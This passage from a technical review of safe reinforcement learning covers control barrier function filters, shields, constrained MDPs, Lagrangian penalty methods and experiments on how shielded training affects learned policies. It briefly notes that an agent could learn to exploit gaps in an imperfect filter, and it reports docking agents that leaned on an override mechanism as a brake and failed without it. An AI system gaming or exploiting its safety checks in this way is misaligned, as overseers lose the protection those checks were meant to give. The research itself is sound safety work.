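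Control barrier functions replace this global calculation with a local test. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require every command to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but on the boundary it may not fall at all. For example, if h is the distance to a wall and α(h) = 0.5h, a robot 4 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 1 metre away at up to 0.5. Some earlier versions did not let h fall anywhere, which needlessly restricted movement well inside the safe set.

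Suppose the system moves as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the command, and the planner proposes the command k(x). The filter then looks for the nearest command that passes the test:

minimize ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough to repeat at every control step. If k(x) passes the test, the filter leaves it unchanged. Ames and colleagues also add the task to the same program, with safety as a hard constraint and progress as a soft one. Their adaptive cruise control therefore drops below its set speed when the car ahead is slower.

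Predictive filters plan further ahead. They check whether any sequence of commands starting with the proposed one can satisfy the constraints, and change the proposed command if none can. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies this approach to racing, where cars drive close to their physical limits and an overcautious filter greatly reduces performance.

### The separation theorem

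Oh and colleagues prove that, contrary to a common assumption among researchers, a filter need not reduce performance if it is perfect and the policy learns with it switched on.

They write Ω* for the largest safe set and A_safe(s) for the actions in state s that are certain to keep the system in Ω*. A filter φ converts a proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a). It is perfect if, in every state of Ω*,

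- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposal a;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

In the filtered MDP, proposing action a in state s therefore gives reward r(s, φ(s, a)) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)). Oh and colleagues compare the filtered MDP with the original MDP restricted to policies that never fail.

They assume that a perfect filter exists and that every training episode starts inside Ω*. The environment, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. Rewards must be bounded, and the discount factor must be below 1. There are also some technical conditions on the sets and functions involved. Under these assumptions, the theorem has three parts:

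- The system never fails during training, whichever learning algorithm controls it.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs of this kind also converges on the filtered MDP, if its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
- If a policy comes within ε of the optimal return in the filtered MDP, then the same policy run through the same filter comes within ε of the best safe policy in the original problem.

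The proof of the last part compares two Bellman equations. In the filtered MDP, the learner maximizes over every possible proposal. In the original problem, the maximum covers only safe actions. But the first property of a perfect filter ensures that it executes nothing except safe actions, and the second ensures that the learner can get any safe action by proposing it. Therefore, for any table of values Q,

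max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over a in A_safe(s) of Q(s, a).

The two problems thus have the same Bellman equation. With discounting, this equation has only one solution, so their optimal values are equal. By definition, a policy's return in the filtered MDP is the return from the actions that the filter executes. A policy that is nearly optimal in the filtered MDP is therefore nearly optimal among safe policies.

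At the occupied doorway, the filter replaces "go through" with "turn back" and leaves "turn back" unchanged. The learner therefore takes a maximum over two actions that each have value 2, while the restricted problem has only one action, also with value 2.

The policy needs no information about φ for any of this, but it must train inside the filter and record the actions it proposes. Q-learning must do the same to anticipate overrides.

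The theorem does not guarantee how fast the agent learns, and filters can slow learning down. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe proposals then lead to the same executed action, which they call action aliasing, so the agent gets little information about how to improve its proposals. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. In principle, this does not lower the best achievable return, because the policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action itself.

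Markgraf and colleagues also compare treating the filter as part of the environment during training, as in the filtered MDP, with treating it as the last layer of the policy. Under mild assumptions, both approaches have the same optimal values, but aliasing does more harm when the filter is part of the policy. In that case, the gradient that should adjust an unsafe proposed action can vanish in some directions.

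### When the assumptions do not hold

A filter may be too strict and block some safe actions. Training with the filter active can still find the best policy it permits, but not policies that need the actions it blocks. In a demonstration from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield that allowed no risk made a drone fly around a building. Shields that allowed a small risk let it fly between the buildings and earn a higher reward.

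An approximate filter may let unsafe actions through, so training is no longer guaranteed to be safe. One of the learned filters that Oh and colleagues used in their Safety Gymnasium runs had this problem, though it still reduced violations. An agent could also learn to exploit such gaps if the unsafe route earns more reward.

Changing a filter after training can make a good policy outdated. Suppose a robot has learned to avoid the doorway because a person is there half the time and turning back reduces its reward by 8. Its operator then installs a new rule under which the robot asks the person to step aside, which reduces its reward by only 1. The short route is now worth 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, but the robot continues to take the long one for 6 until it trains again. Changes during training are also a problem. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to choose replacement actions in the same way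 throughout, because otherwise the shield and environment do not form a single fixed MDP. Some shields adjust their risk threshold as the learner improves, and this convergence argument does not cover them while they change.

A filter can also have memory. The water-tank shield allows the valve to open depending partly on how long ago it closed, so the water level alone does not determine what happens when the learner proposes an action. For such shields, the convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues assumes that the learner can observe the shield's internal state. They write that a learner "does not even need to know that it is shielded", but it may still need to observe that state to learn the best policy.

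Finally, an engineer may add the filter only at deployment. A perfect filter still keeps the system safe, but the theorem no longer guarantees a good return. In the original doorway example, a policy trained without the rule gets a return of 4 when 6 was possible. The loss can be much larger, because the system may never reach its goal.

### Filters added to a finished controller

Control engineers often design a controller for the task, prove that it reaches its target, and then add a safety filter. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse the resulting system in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. Their nominal controller brings the system to its target from every starting point, but adding the filter, which keeps the system safe, may cause it to settle permanently somewhere else.

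Write F(x) = f(x) + g(x)k(x) for the motion under the nominal controller, and G(x) for the matrix of weights that the filter uses to measure the size of a correction. A state x* other than the target is a resting point of the filtered system exactly when

h(x*) = 0 and F(x*) = δ g(x*) G(x*)⁻¹ g(x*)ᵀ ∇h(x*) for some δ < 0.

The first equation places x* on the boundary of the safe set. The second means that the nominal controller pushes the system outward and the filter's correction exactly cancels that push. In the simplest case, where the command sets the velocity and all directions have equal weight, the condition becomes F(x*) = δ∇h(x*). The nominal command then points straight into the obstacle, with no sideways component to carry the robot around it.

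For example, suppose a robot's target is at (0, 0) and a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (2, 0). At position (x, y), the nominal controller commands the velocity (−x, −cy), where c determines how strongly it corrects sideways errors. At (3, 0), on the far side of the obstacle, the commanded velocity points straight into the obstacle, so the filter stops the robot.

If c = 1, the resting point at (3, 0) is unstable, so a robot pushed slightly to one side slides around the obstacle and reaches the target. If c is greater than 3, the controller pulls the robot back toward the line through the obstacle's centre faster than the robot can slide around, so it returns to (3, 0) after small disturbances and stays there. With c = 6, the robot returns to (3, 0) from every point on the obstacle's edge within about 66 degrees of it, measured from the obstacle's centre.

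Mestres and colleagues show that the resting points are the same for every valid choice of h and α, so making the filter respond earlier or later does not remove them. For a two-dimensional system with one bounded obstacle, they also prove that the number of resting points is odd and that there is one more unstable point than stable points, as long as each point is clearly one or the other. The best possible outcome is therefore a single unstable point. With c = 6, there are one stable point and two unstable ones.

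Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional example in which a filtered system can circle forever on the surface of a ball-shaped obstacle. They show that a steep enough α prevents such cycles in two dimensions.

In other cases, the system moves away without limit. This has been proved for certain linear systems that have fewer controls than state variables and a safe set with a flat boundary. But this result is weaker evidence against unaware planning, because it applies to every controller that keeps the system safe when it starts in the affected states. A better planner could at most keep the system out of those states. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) notes that filters of this type are used in adaptive cruise control, walking robots and aircraft.

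### The barred door

The doorway example can produce the same deadlock. Suppose the door is halfway along the short route and is barred all day. If the rule makes the robot stand still at the door, the unaware planner keeps proposing "go through" and the rule keeps blocking it. This is a resting point because the rule cancels exactly the motion the planner proposes.

If the rule sends the robot back to the start, the planner again compares 8 with 6 and sends it to the same door. The robot loses 2 on each round trip. After three trips it has lost 6, more than it would lose on the whole long route, and it is no closer to its goal. This endless repetition resembles a limit cycle.

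A policy trained with the rule switched on could learn to go back and take the long route, for a return of 10 − 1 − 1 − 4 = 4. If the door were barred every day, it would take the long route immediately and get 6. However, on the first day the robot needs to remember that it has seen the bar. If its state doesn't include this, the start looks the same before and after a failed attempt, and a fixed policy may choose the short route again. Training inside the filter does not solve this problem if the state omits information the next decision depends on.

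### Removing the resting points

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, train the nominal controller with the filter on. They simulate the filtered system from 512 starting points at a time, measure how far it stays from the target, and adjust the controller, the weights G and the slope of α to reduce this distance. A further constraint ensures that the nominal controller would still reach the target without the filter.

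In their test with one round obstacle, the original controller had a stable resting point on the obstacle's edge. After training, all the simulated paths reached the target, in a pattern that suggested a single unstable resting point remained. In the example above, lowering c below 3 would have the same effect. With five elliptical obstacles inside a rectangular workspace, the original controller had three stable resting points. Training left only unstable ones, and every sampled path reached the target.

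These tests used a simulated point robot whose command directly sets its velocity, so they do not show how well the method works for vehicles with momentum. For some safe sets, no adjustment of this kind can succeed. Mestres and colleagues give an example in which every point on a straight stretch of the boundary is a resting point for every linear controller that would reach the target without a filter.

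For linear systems with one flat boundary, *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives a nominal controller that reaches the target without ever triggering the filter. The controller satisfies the constraint on its own, so the filter is only a backup.

Designers can also change the filter. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds convergence requirements to a predictive filter, because a system can satisfy the safety constraints without settling where it should. Designers can also give the planner predictions of the filter's behaviour, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) calls filter-aware motion planning.

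### Why the theorem and the deadlocks are compatible

The separation theorem does not cover the deadlocked controllers because, like the ones that chatter, they were designed without accounting for the filter. At (3, 0) in the obstacle example, a sideways command is safe, so a perfect filter would allow it, and the robot could then go around the obstacle to its target. If the reward favours reaching the target, staying at (3, 0) is not optimal in the filtered MDP, so the theorem does not predict that a well-trained policy would stay there.

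Barrier-function filters are usually not perfect in the theorem's sense, since they can limit speed well inside the safe set. This strictness does not explain the deadlocks, because the resting points lie on the boundary, where even a perfect filter has to block outward motion. The resting points also stay in place when the designer makes the filter more permissive by choosing a steeper α.

Chen and colleagues' method is close to the approach the theorem supports, because it optimizes the controller through the filter. Yet an unstable resting point remains even in their best case with one obstacle, because their controllers are continuous, meaning that nearby positions get similar commands. Some starting points lead around the obstacle to the left and others to the right, and a continuous controller must have a dividing line between them from which the robot goes neither way. The theorem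 also allows policies with sudden jumps, which can send the robot left from that line.

The theorem guarantees only the best safe return for the given reward, which may not involve reaching the goal. At the barred door, going back and taking the long route incurs a penalty of 5. If the reward for reaching the goal were only 4 and waiting had no penalty, the optimal policy for a robot already at the door would be to stand there forever.

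## Theory: putting the constraint inside the planner's objective

A designer can make the planner itself avoid overrides by counting each one as a cost and limiting the total. The standard model for this is the constrained MDP (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In a CMDP, each step produces a cost c as well as a reward r. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The aim is to

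maximize J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d,

where d is the budget. The budget limits the average over many runs, so a single run may exceed it.

If the model is small and known, linear programming can find the best policy. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem is linear.

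### How a price on cost reaches earlier decisions

For larger problems, most methods turn the budget into a price λ on each unit of cost. The result is the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [ C(π) − d ], with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy. The best policy is therefore that of an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, and its values obey the ordinary Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r, c | s, a) [ r − λc + γ v(s′) ].

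This equation carries the penalty back to earlier states, as it does any other loss. If a policy leads to a violation of cost 1 after k steps with probability q, the value of its starting state falls by λγᵏq. With λ = 4, γ = 0.99 and an even chance of a violation ten steps later, the loss is about 1.8. The planner can therefore change course ten steps early, which a rule that acts only when triggered would not by itself make it do.

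Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach with multiplier λ. The right λ is the one that minimizes g. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) shows that under suitable conditions there is no duality gap, which means that this minimum equals the best return within the budget.

### The doorway on a budget

Suppose the designer counts each stop at the occupied doorway as a cost of 1 and sets the budget at d = 0.1. The designer leaves the detour's penalty of 8 out of the reward, expecting the budget to limit stops. The person is in the doorway half the time. If the robot takes the short route with probability x, its reward is 8x + 6(1 − x) = 6 + 2x and its expected cost is 0.5x. The budget allows x to be at most 0.2, which gives a measured return of 6.4.

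The two routes are equally good when 8 − 0.5λ = 6, so λ is 4. The function g(λ) = max(8 − 0.5λ, 6) + 0.1λ is also smallest there. It is 7.2 at λ = 2, 6.4 at λ = 4 and 6.8 at λ = 8. The minimum of 6.4 equals the best return within the budget.

But the robot still has to make the detours. Its true return is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6, which is better than the unaware planner's 4 but worse than the 6 it would get by always taking the long route. The budget implies a penalty of 4 per stop, but each stop actually lowers the return by 8.

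The same budget implies different prices depending on how often the doorway is occupied:

| Chance of a person in the doorway | Share of trips on the short route | Price λ | True return with the budget | True return, unaware planner | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 10 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4 | 5.6 | 4 | 6 |
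| 1 | 10% | 2 | 5.4 | 0 | 6 |

At 0.2 the penalty is too high, and the robot does slightly worse than a planner that ignores the rule. At 1 the penalty is so low that the robot takes the short route on one trip in ten, even though it is certain to be stopped. An internalized constraint therefore helps only to the extent that its budget and penalty are right. If the designer instead dropped the budget and subtracted the 8 from the reward, the planner would get the best possible return in every row. Budgets make more sense for harms that are hard to put on the same scale as the task reward, such as injuries.

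The solution also has to be random, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that knowing the right λ is therefore not enough to find it. At λ = 4, always taking the short route, always taking the long one and every mixture of the two have the same value, yet always taking the short route has an expected cost of 0.5, five times the budget. The post adds that random choices are hard to justify in applications such as self-driving cars, where people want to know why the system acted as it did. But restricting the search to deterministic policies makes the problem much harder. Even checking whether any such policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in general.

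The best choice at a fork can also depend on trips that never reach it. If half of all trips start in a building without risky doorways, the robot can take the short route on 40% of the remaining trips within the same average budget, although nothing at the fork has changed. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports a related problem in which, with a constraint on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may break Bellman's principle of optimality. This principle requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state it has reached. Constraints on each individual run do not cause this problem.

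### Learning the price

Designers rarely know λ in advance, so Lagrangian methods adjust it during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α [ C(π) − d ]).

λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. With a small enough α, λ in the doorway example soon stays close to 4. When λ is just below 4, the robot always takes the short route and λ rises by 0.4α per update. When λ is just above 4, the robot always takes the long route and λ falls by 0.1α per update. The robot therefore takes the short route in about one update out of five, which meets the budget on average over the course of training. But no single policy along the way mixes the two routes, so an engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment may get a robot that always takes the short one.

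A neural network changes its choices more gradually, but it can oscillate too. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) show a simulated robot whose cost and λ rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They attribute this to the usual update of λ, which adds up past violations. Control theory calls this integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller overshoots. They added one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing, which damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

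Other researchers have had less success with this remedy. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the new update and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated safety tasks, notes that the added terms themselves cause oscillations if they are too strong. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tries to improve the update with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instability is still a widely recognized problem with a single λ. It gets worse when a network sets a separate λ for each state, partly because the network may penalize safe states near hazards.

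The right penalty weight also varies greatly between tasks. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that results are highly sensitive to this weight, λ. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The highest weight that preserved at least 75% of the return achieved with no penalty was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

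### Violations during training

Lagrangian methods learn the penalty weight λ from violations. In the doorway example, if λ starts at 0 and α is 0.1, λ rises by 0.04 per update and takes 100 updates to reach 4. If each update uses 100 trips, the person in the doorway will have stopped the robot about 5,000 times by then, which is fine in a simulator but not on a factory floor. Stooke and colleagues note that the convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. A perfect filter prevents violations from the first step.

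Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy during training close to the budget. Their algorithm, CPO, uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. The estimates are reliable only near the current policy, so the new policy must stay within a small distance δ of the old one, called a trust region. If the algorithm solves this problem exactly, and the current policy is a feasible starting point, the new policy satisfies

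C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, caused by the new policy's choice of action. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks. CPO also solves the problem only approximately in practice.

Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO in an earlier comparison on simulated robots. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) still lists both among the common approaches. But in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) credit neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian, a popular Lagrangian method, with a theoretical guarantee of safety during or after training.

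### Averages that hide disasters

A budget of 0.1 allows a cost of 0.1 on every trip, but it also allows a cost of 1,000 on one trip in 10,000. *Saute RL* includes a test with a simulated car that shows how much an average can hide. The percentiles in this table give the cost that 90% or 99% of episodes did not exceed during training:

| Method | Mean task return | Mean cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
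|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian method with a tail-risk measure | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The tail-risk measure in the third row is conditional value at risk, the average cost in the worst fraction of episodes. *TRC* (2023) uses the same measure in a trust-region method. If the designer of the doorway robot applied the budget of 0.1 to the worst tenth of trips, at most one trip in 100 could involve a stop, so the robot could take the short route only 2% of the time. A tail-risk limit is stricter than a limit on the average, but the car's 99th percentile of 39 shows that rare, high-cost episodes can remain.

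A zero budget rules them out, because if costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. But this can be wasteful. If a person is in the doorway on one trip in 100, the short route has a true return of 7.92, yet a zero budget forces the robot to take the long route for a return of 6. With a zero budget, the Lagrangian update also can never lower λ, because C(π) − 0 is never negative, so violations early in training raise λ permanently. In some environments, such as a windy one, there may be no policy that satisfies a zero budget.

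Designers can instead limit the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues point out that this probability is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted budget of 0.001 expected unsafe steps therefore keeps the probability at or below 1 in 1,000. An expected budget can limit rare disasters if it counts the right event and is low enough. Learning to meet a very low budget is difficult because a learner that has to keep failures below one in a million would need millions of runs to measure how often they happen. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often use external mechanisms, such as safety filters, for limits that must hold at every step.

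### Shields with a risk budget

Several hybrid methods include the remaining budget in the state, so the planner can account for it. Sauté does this and changes the reward according to how much budget is left. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) combines the idea with a shield that keeps the total risk of failure within a limit.

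For example, suppose the building is quiet on half of the robot's trips and busy on the other half, and the robot finds out which after leaving its charger. The doorway is occupied on 20% of quiet trips and 50% of busy ones. The designer counts a stop as a failure and limits its probability to 0.1. The method then works as follows:

1. For each state s, compute β(s), the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from there. This is 1 at a failure, and elsewhere β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′). At the charger β is 0, because the robot can take the long route. At the occupied doorway it is 1. The algorithm uses an upper estimate of β, since an estimate that is too low would invalidate the guarantee.
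2. Add to the state a number q, the risk that the robot may still take. It starts at 0.1.
3. At each decision, the agent chooses an action and assigns a risk α(s′) to every possible next state. The shield requires Σ P(s′ | s, a) α(s′) ≤ q, so the assigned risks cannot exceed the remaining risk on average. It also requires α(s′) ≥ β(s′), so the agent never assigns less risk than it needs.
4. When the robot reaches s′, its new q is α(s′). Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy under these rules.

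At the charger, the agent can assign a risk of 0.2 to a quiet building and 0 to a busy one, for an average of 0.1. If the building is quiet, the short route leads to an occupied doorway with probability 0.2, which is exactly the risk available, so the shield allows it. If the building is busy, the short route needs a risk of 0.5 and the robot has none, so the shield allows only the long route. The true return is 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.2, the best possible in this example. Assigning a risk of 0.1 to both cases would lead to random mixtures of routes and a return of 5.9.

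Because q is part of the state, the agent can learn that risk taken now limits its choices later. The shield also lets the agent randomize between actions as long as the average risk stays within the limit. So if every trip is busy, the robot can take the short route 20% of the time, which gives the same true return as before, 5.6. The shield enforces whatever budget it is given, even a badly chosen one.

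Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall prove that the probability of failure stays within the limit during and after training. With exact values of β, the best policy under the shield is also the best that respects the limit. The method needs a finite model of everything that affects safety, and the extra number in the state can slow learning. When the limit is zero, the shield is almost the same as the one by Alshiekh and colleagues.

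*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) finds that when some risk is acceptable, a shield cannot combine the strongest guarantees of safety and of permissiveness. The shields it proposes must make assumptions about how safe the policy would have been on paths it did not take. The risk-budget method probably avoids this conflict because the agent commits in advance to how much risk it will take on each path.

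*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) removes the need for a model. Its shield uses a learned estimate of the lowest expected future cost after each action. If the expected cost t of the policy's proposed choices exceeds the remaining budget x, the shield switches to the safest action with probability (t − x)/(t − b), where b is the expected cost of the safest action. At the original doorway, ignoring discounting, this probability is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0) = 0.8, so a robot that always proposes the short route takes it 20% of the time. A classic shield that treated every possible stop as a violation would always block the short route.

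Without a model, the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. If their largest error is Δ, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), provided the budget covers the estimated minimum cost at the start. With Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess can reach 2, which matters little for a budget of 10 but makes a budget of 0.1 almost meaningless. The proof that the method can reach the best return applies only to environments without randomness.

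A further extension can limit how often the system gets into situations that call for outside help. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) tests a requirement that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent always remains in states from which its chance of avoiding failure forever is at least 0.6. The paper suggests that a human might take over in other states, so the requirement would limit the chance of ever needing a takeover to 10%. If the model is known, the shield enforces the requirement throughout training, and the agent learns to maximize its reward within that limit.

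## Training experiments: learning with and without a shield

A policy trained with a shield may learn to respect the constraint, or it may rely on the shield to enforce it. Both kinds of policy look safe while the shield is on, because the shield prevents violations. Researchers therefore train some agents with a shield and some without, then test every trained policy with the shield on and with it off.

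Turning the shield off shows what the policy itself has learned. A policy is dependent on its shield if it is safe or successful only while the shield is on. Turning the shield on for a policy trained without one gives a rough measure of anticipation failure, because the policy never experienced overrides in training.

### Docking a spacecraft

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran this test on 880 agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They use the aerospace term run time assurance (RTA) for a component that overrides unsafe commands. Simplex RTA switches to a backup controller at the last moment, while a minimal-correction filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. Both come in an explicit version, which uses a safe set defined in advance, and an implicit version, which simulates the backup controller to check whether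 it could still keep the craft safe.

The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. A docking craft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The RTA enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

Hamilton and colleagues trained agents in five ways:

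- without RTA or any safety penalty;
- without RTA, but with a penalty for each violation;
- with RTA and no penalty;
- with RTA and a penalty for each override;
- with RTA, recording the corrected action in the training data in place of the proposed one.

For each combination of task, algorithm, RTA type and training method, they trained ten agents from different random seeds and tested each finished policy 100 times. Docking agents that used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, trained for about a million steps. In two-dimensional docking with implicit simplex RTA, the PPO agents had these results:

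| Training | Success, RTA on | Overrides per episode | Success, RTA off | Steps in violation per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RTA, no penalty | 73% | 191 | 27% | 144 |
| No RTA, penalty for violations | 91% | 0.6 | 93% | 1 |
| RTA, no penalty | 92% | 137 | 34% | 148 |
| RTA, penalty for overrides | 73% | 108 | 46% | 148 |
| RTA, corrected action recorded | 2% | 456 | 0% | 90 |

Agents that trained with RTA and no penalty docked 92% of the time with it on and 34% with it off. Without RTA, they broke the limits on 148 of the 176 steps in an average episode. They seem to have used the RTA as a brake. With it on, their episodes lasted 483 steps on average, compared with 709 for the agents that had learned from penalties for violations. These agents were not penalized for overrides, so relying on them was a sensible way to earn reward. They depended on the RTA, but they hardly failed to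 anticipate it, since they did well under the overrides they encountered.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with RTA always carries a risk of dependence, but a gap between the two test conditions is weak evidence that the RTA made the policy worse. The agents that trained with neither RTA nor a penalty show almost as large a gap, 73% against 27%. Neither group had a speeding penalty in its reward, so neither had much reason to learn the speed limit.

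The pendulum agents mostly did not come to depend on the RTA. PPO agents trained with the RTA and no penalty scored 988 out of 1,000 whether the RTA was on or off, and never triggered it in the final tests. The task reward already favours keeping the pendulum upright, and a violation ends the episode, so the RTA added little. The PPO agents used a discount factor of 0, so they aimed only for the next reward. The pendulum results therefore can't show whether PPO learns to plan around later overrides.

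Recording the corrected action made PPO fail almost everywhere. These agents kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the RTA on, but for an average of only 65 with the RTA off. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that frequent corrections near the boundary kept the agents from exploring alternatives. Another likely cause is that the unsafe proposals never enter the data, so the agents don't learn to avoid them, as with a table-based learner that records executed actions.

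### Which penalty worked better

The penalty for overrides didn't prevent dependence in two-dimensional docking with implicit simplex RTA, probably because it was too small. The penalty was 0.001 for each step with an override, while the reward for docking was 1. The 108 overrides in an average episode therefore reduced the total reward by only about 0.11.

In three dimensions, agents trained with the same type of RTA and the same penalty almost never triggered it. They docked 89% of the time with the RTA on and 92% with it off. Low returns among the unpenalized agents suggest that the craft could still exceed the speed limit under this RTA. Each step over the limit carries a further penalty of at least 0.1, which would have given the penalized agents a much stronger reason to slow down. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to later work.

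Their overall verdict is that a plain penalty for violations, without RTA, trained the best policies for use without RTA. They recommend the penalty for overrides if training itself has to be safe. The success rates of PPO agents with RTA off are less clear-cut:

| RTA type in the experiment | 2D, violation penalty | 2D, override penalty | 3D, violation penalty | 3D, override penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
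| Explicit simplex | 68% | 89% | 89% | 93% |
| Explicit minimal correction | 69% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Implicit simplex | 93% | 46% | 79% | 92% |
| Implicit minimal correction | 76% | 77% | 80% | 0% |

The override penalty did at least as well as the violation penalty in six of the eight comparisons, but failed badly in the other two. Success rates also don't reflect speeding. With explicit minimal correction in two dimensions, agents trained with the override penalty docked 80% of the time but broke the speed limit for 153 steps per episode, compared with about one step for agents trained with the violation penalty. The violation penalty was more dependable, which supports the verdict.

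The violation penalty columns also show roughly how noisy the results are. These agents trained without any RTA, so its type shouldn't have affected them, yet their success in two dimensions ranged from 68% to 93%. Unless the set-ups differed in some other way, chance alone can make groups of ten agents differ by 25 points. The lead of 89% over 68% is therefore not very informative. The fall from 92% to 34% is more reliable because it compares the same policies under two conditions.

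In three dimensions, the implicit minimal-correction filter blocked the task, so learning to anticipate it did not help. The filter overrode every command in nearly every episode, and agents succeeded about 3% of the time with it on, however they had trained. With the filter off, agents trained with the violation penalty docked 80% of the time.

SAC, an off-policy algorithm, rarely docked. Its best average in any docking condition was 11%, partly because the environment's designers had chosen the rewards to suit PPO. The docking tests therefore can't show whether on-policy algorithms benefit more from RTA, although Hamilton and colleagues conclude that they do.

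### A shield that hides the danger

In the docking experiments, agents that trained with RTA were not penalized for breaking the limit by themselves. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the same game rewards with and without a shield, which makes the shield's effect on learning easier to see. Their agents play a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake.

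Each time the agent's snake enters a corridor, the shield computes how likely each direction at the next crossing is to lead to a collision in the next few moves, accounting for every move the other snake could make. The shield then blocks directions that are too risky, but always leaves the safest one open. In one experiment, the agent earned 10 points per apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. These rewards encouraged it to approach the other snake and try to cut it off.

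Könighofer and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps each. They also tried an "informed" shield, which penalizes the agent by 100 for every blocked action, including actions it has not proposed. A strict shield blocks any action with a collision risk above 1%, and a loose one blocks any above 50%. All the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one during training. Each finished agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one:

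| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

The agent that trained without a shield lost games through collisions and learned to avoid them. The strict shield protected its agent from those losses, which left the agent with much less to learn from and, in this case, less able to cope without the shield.

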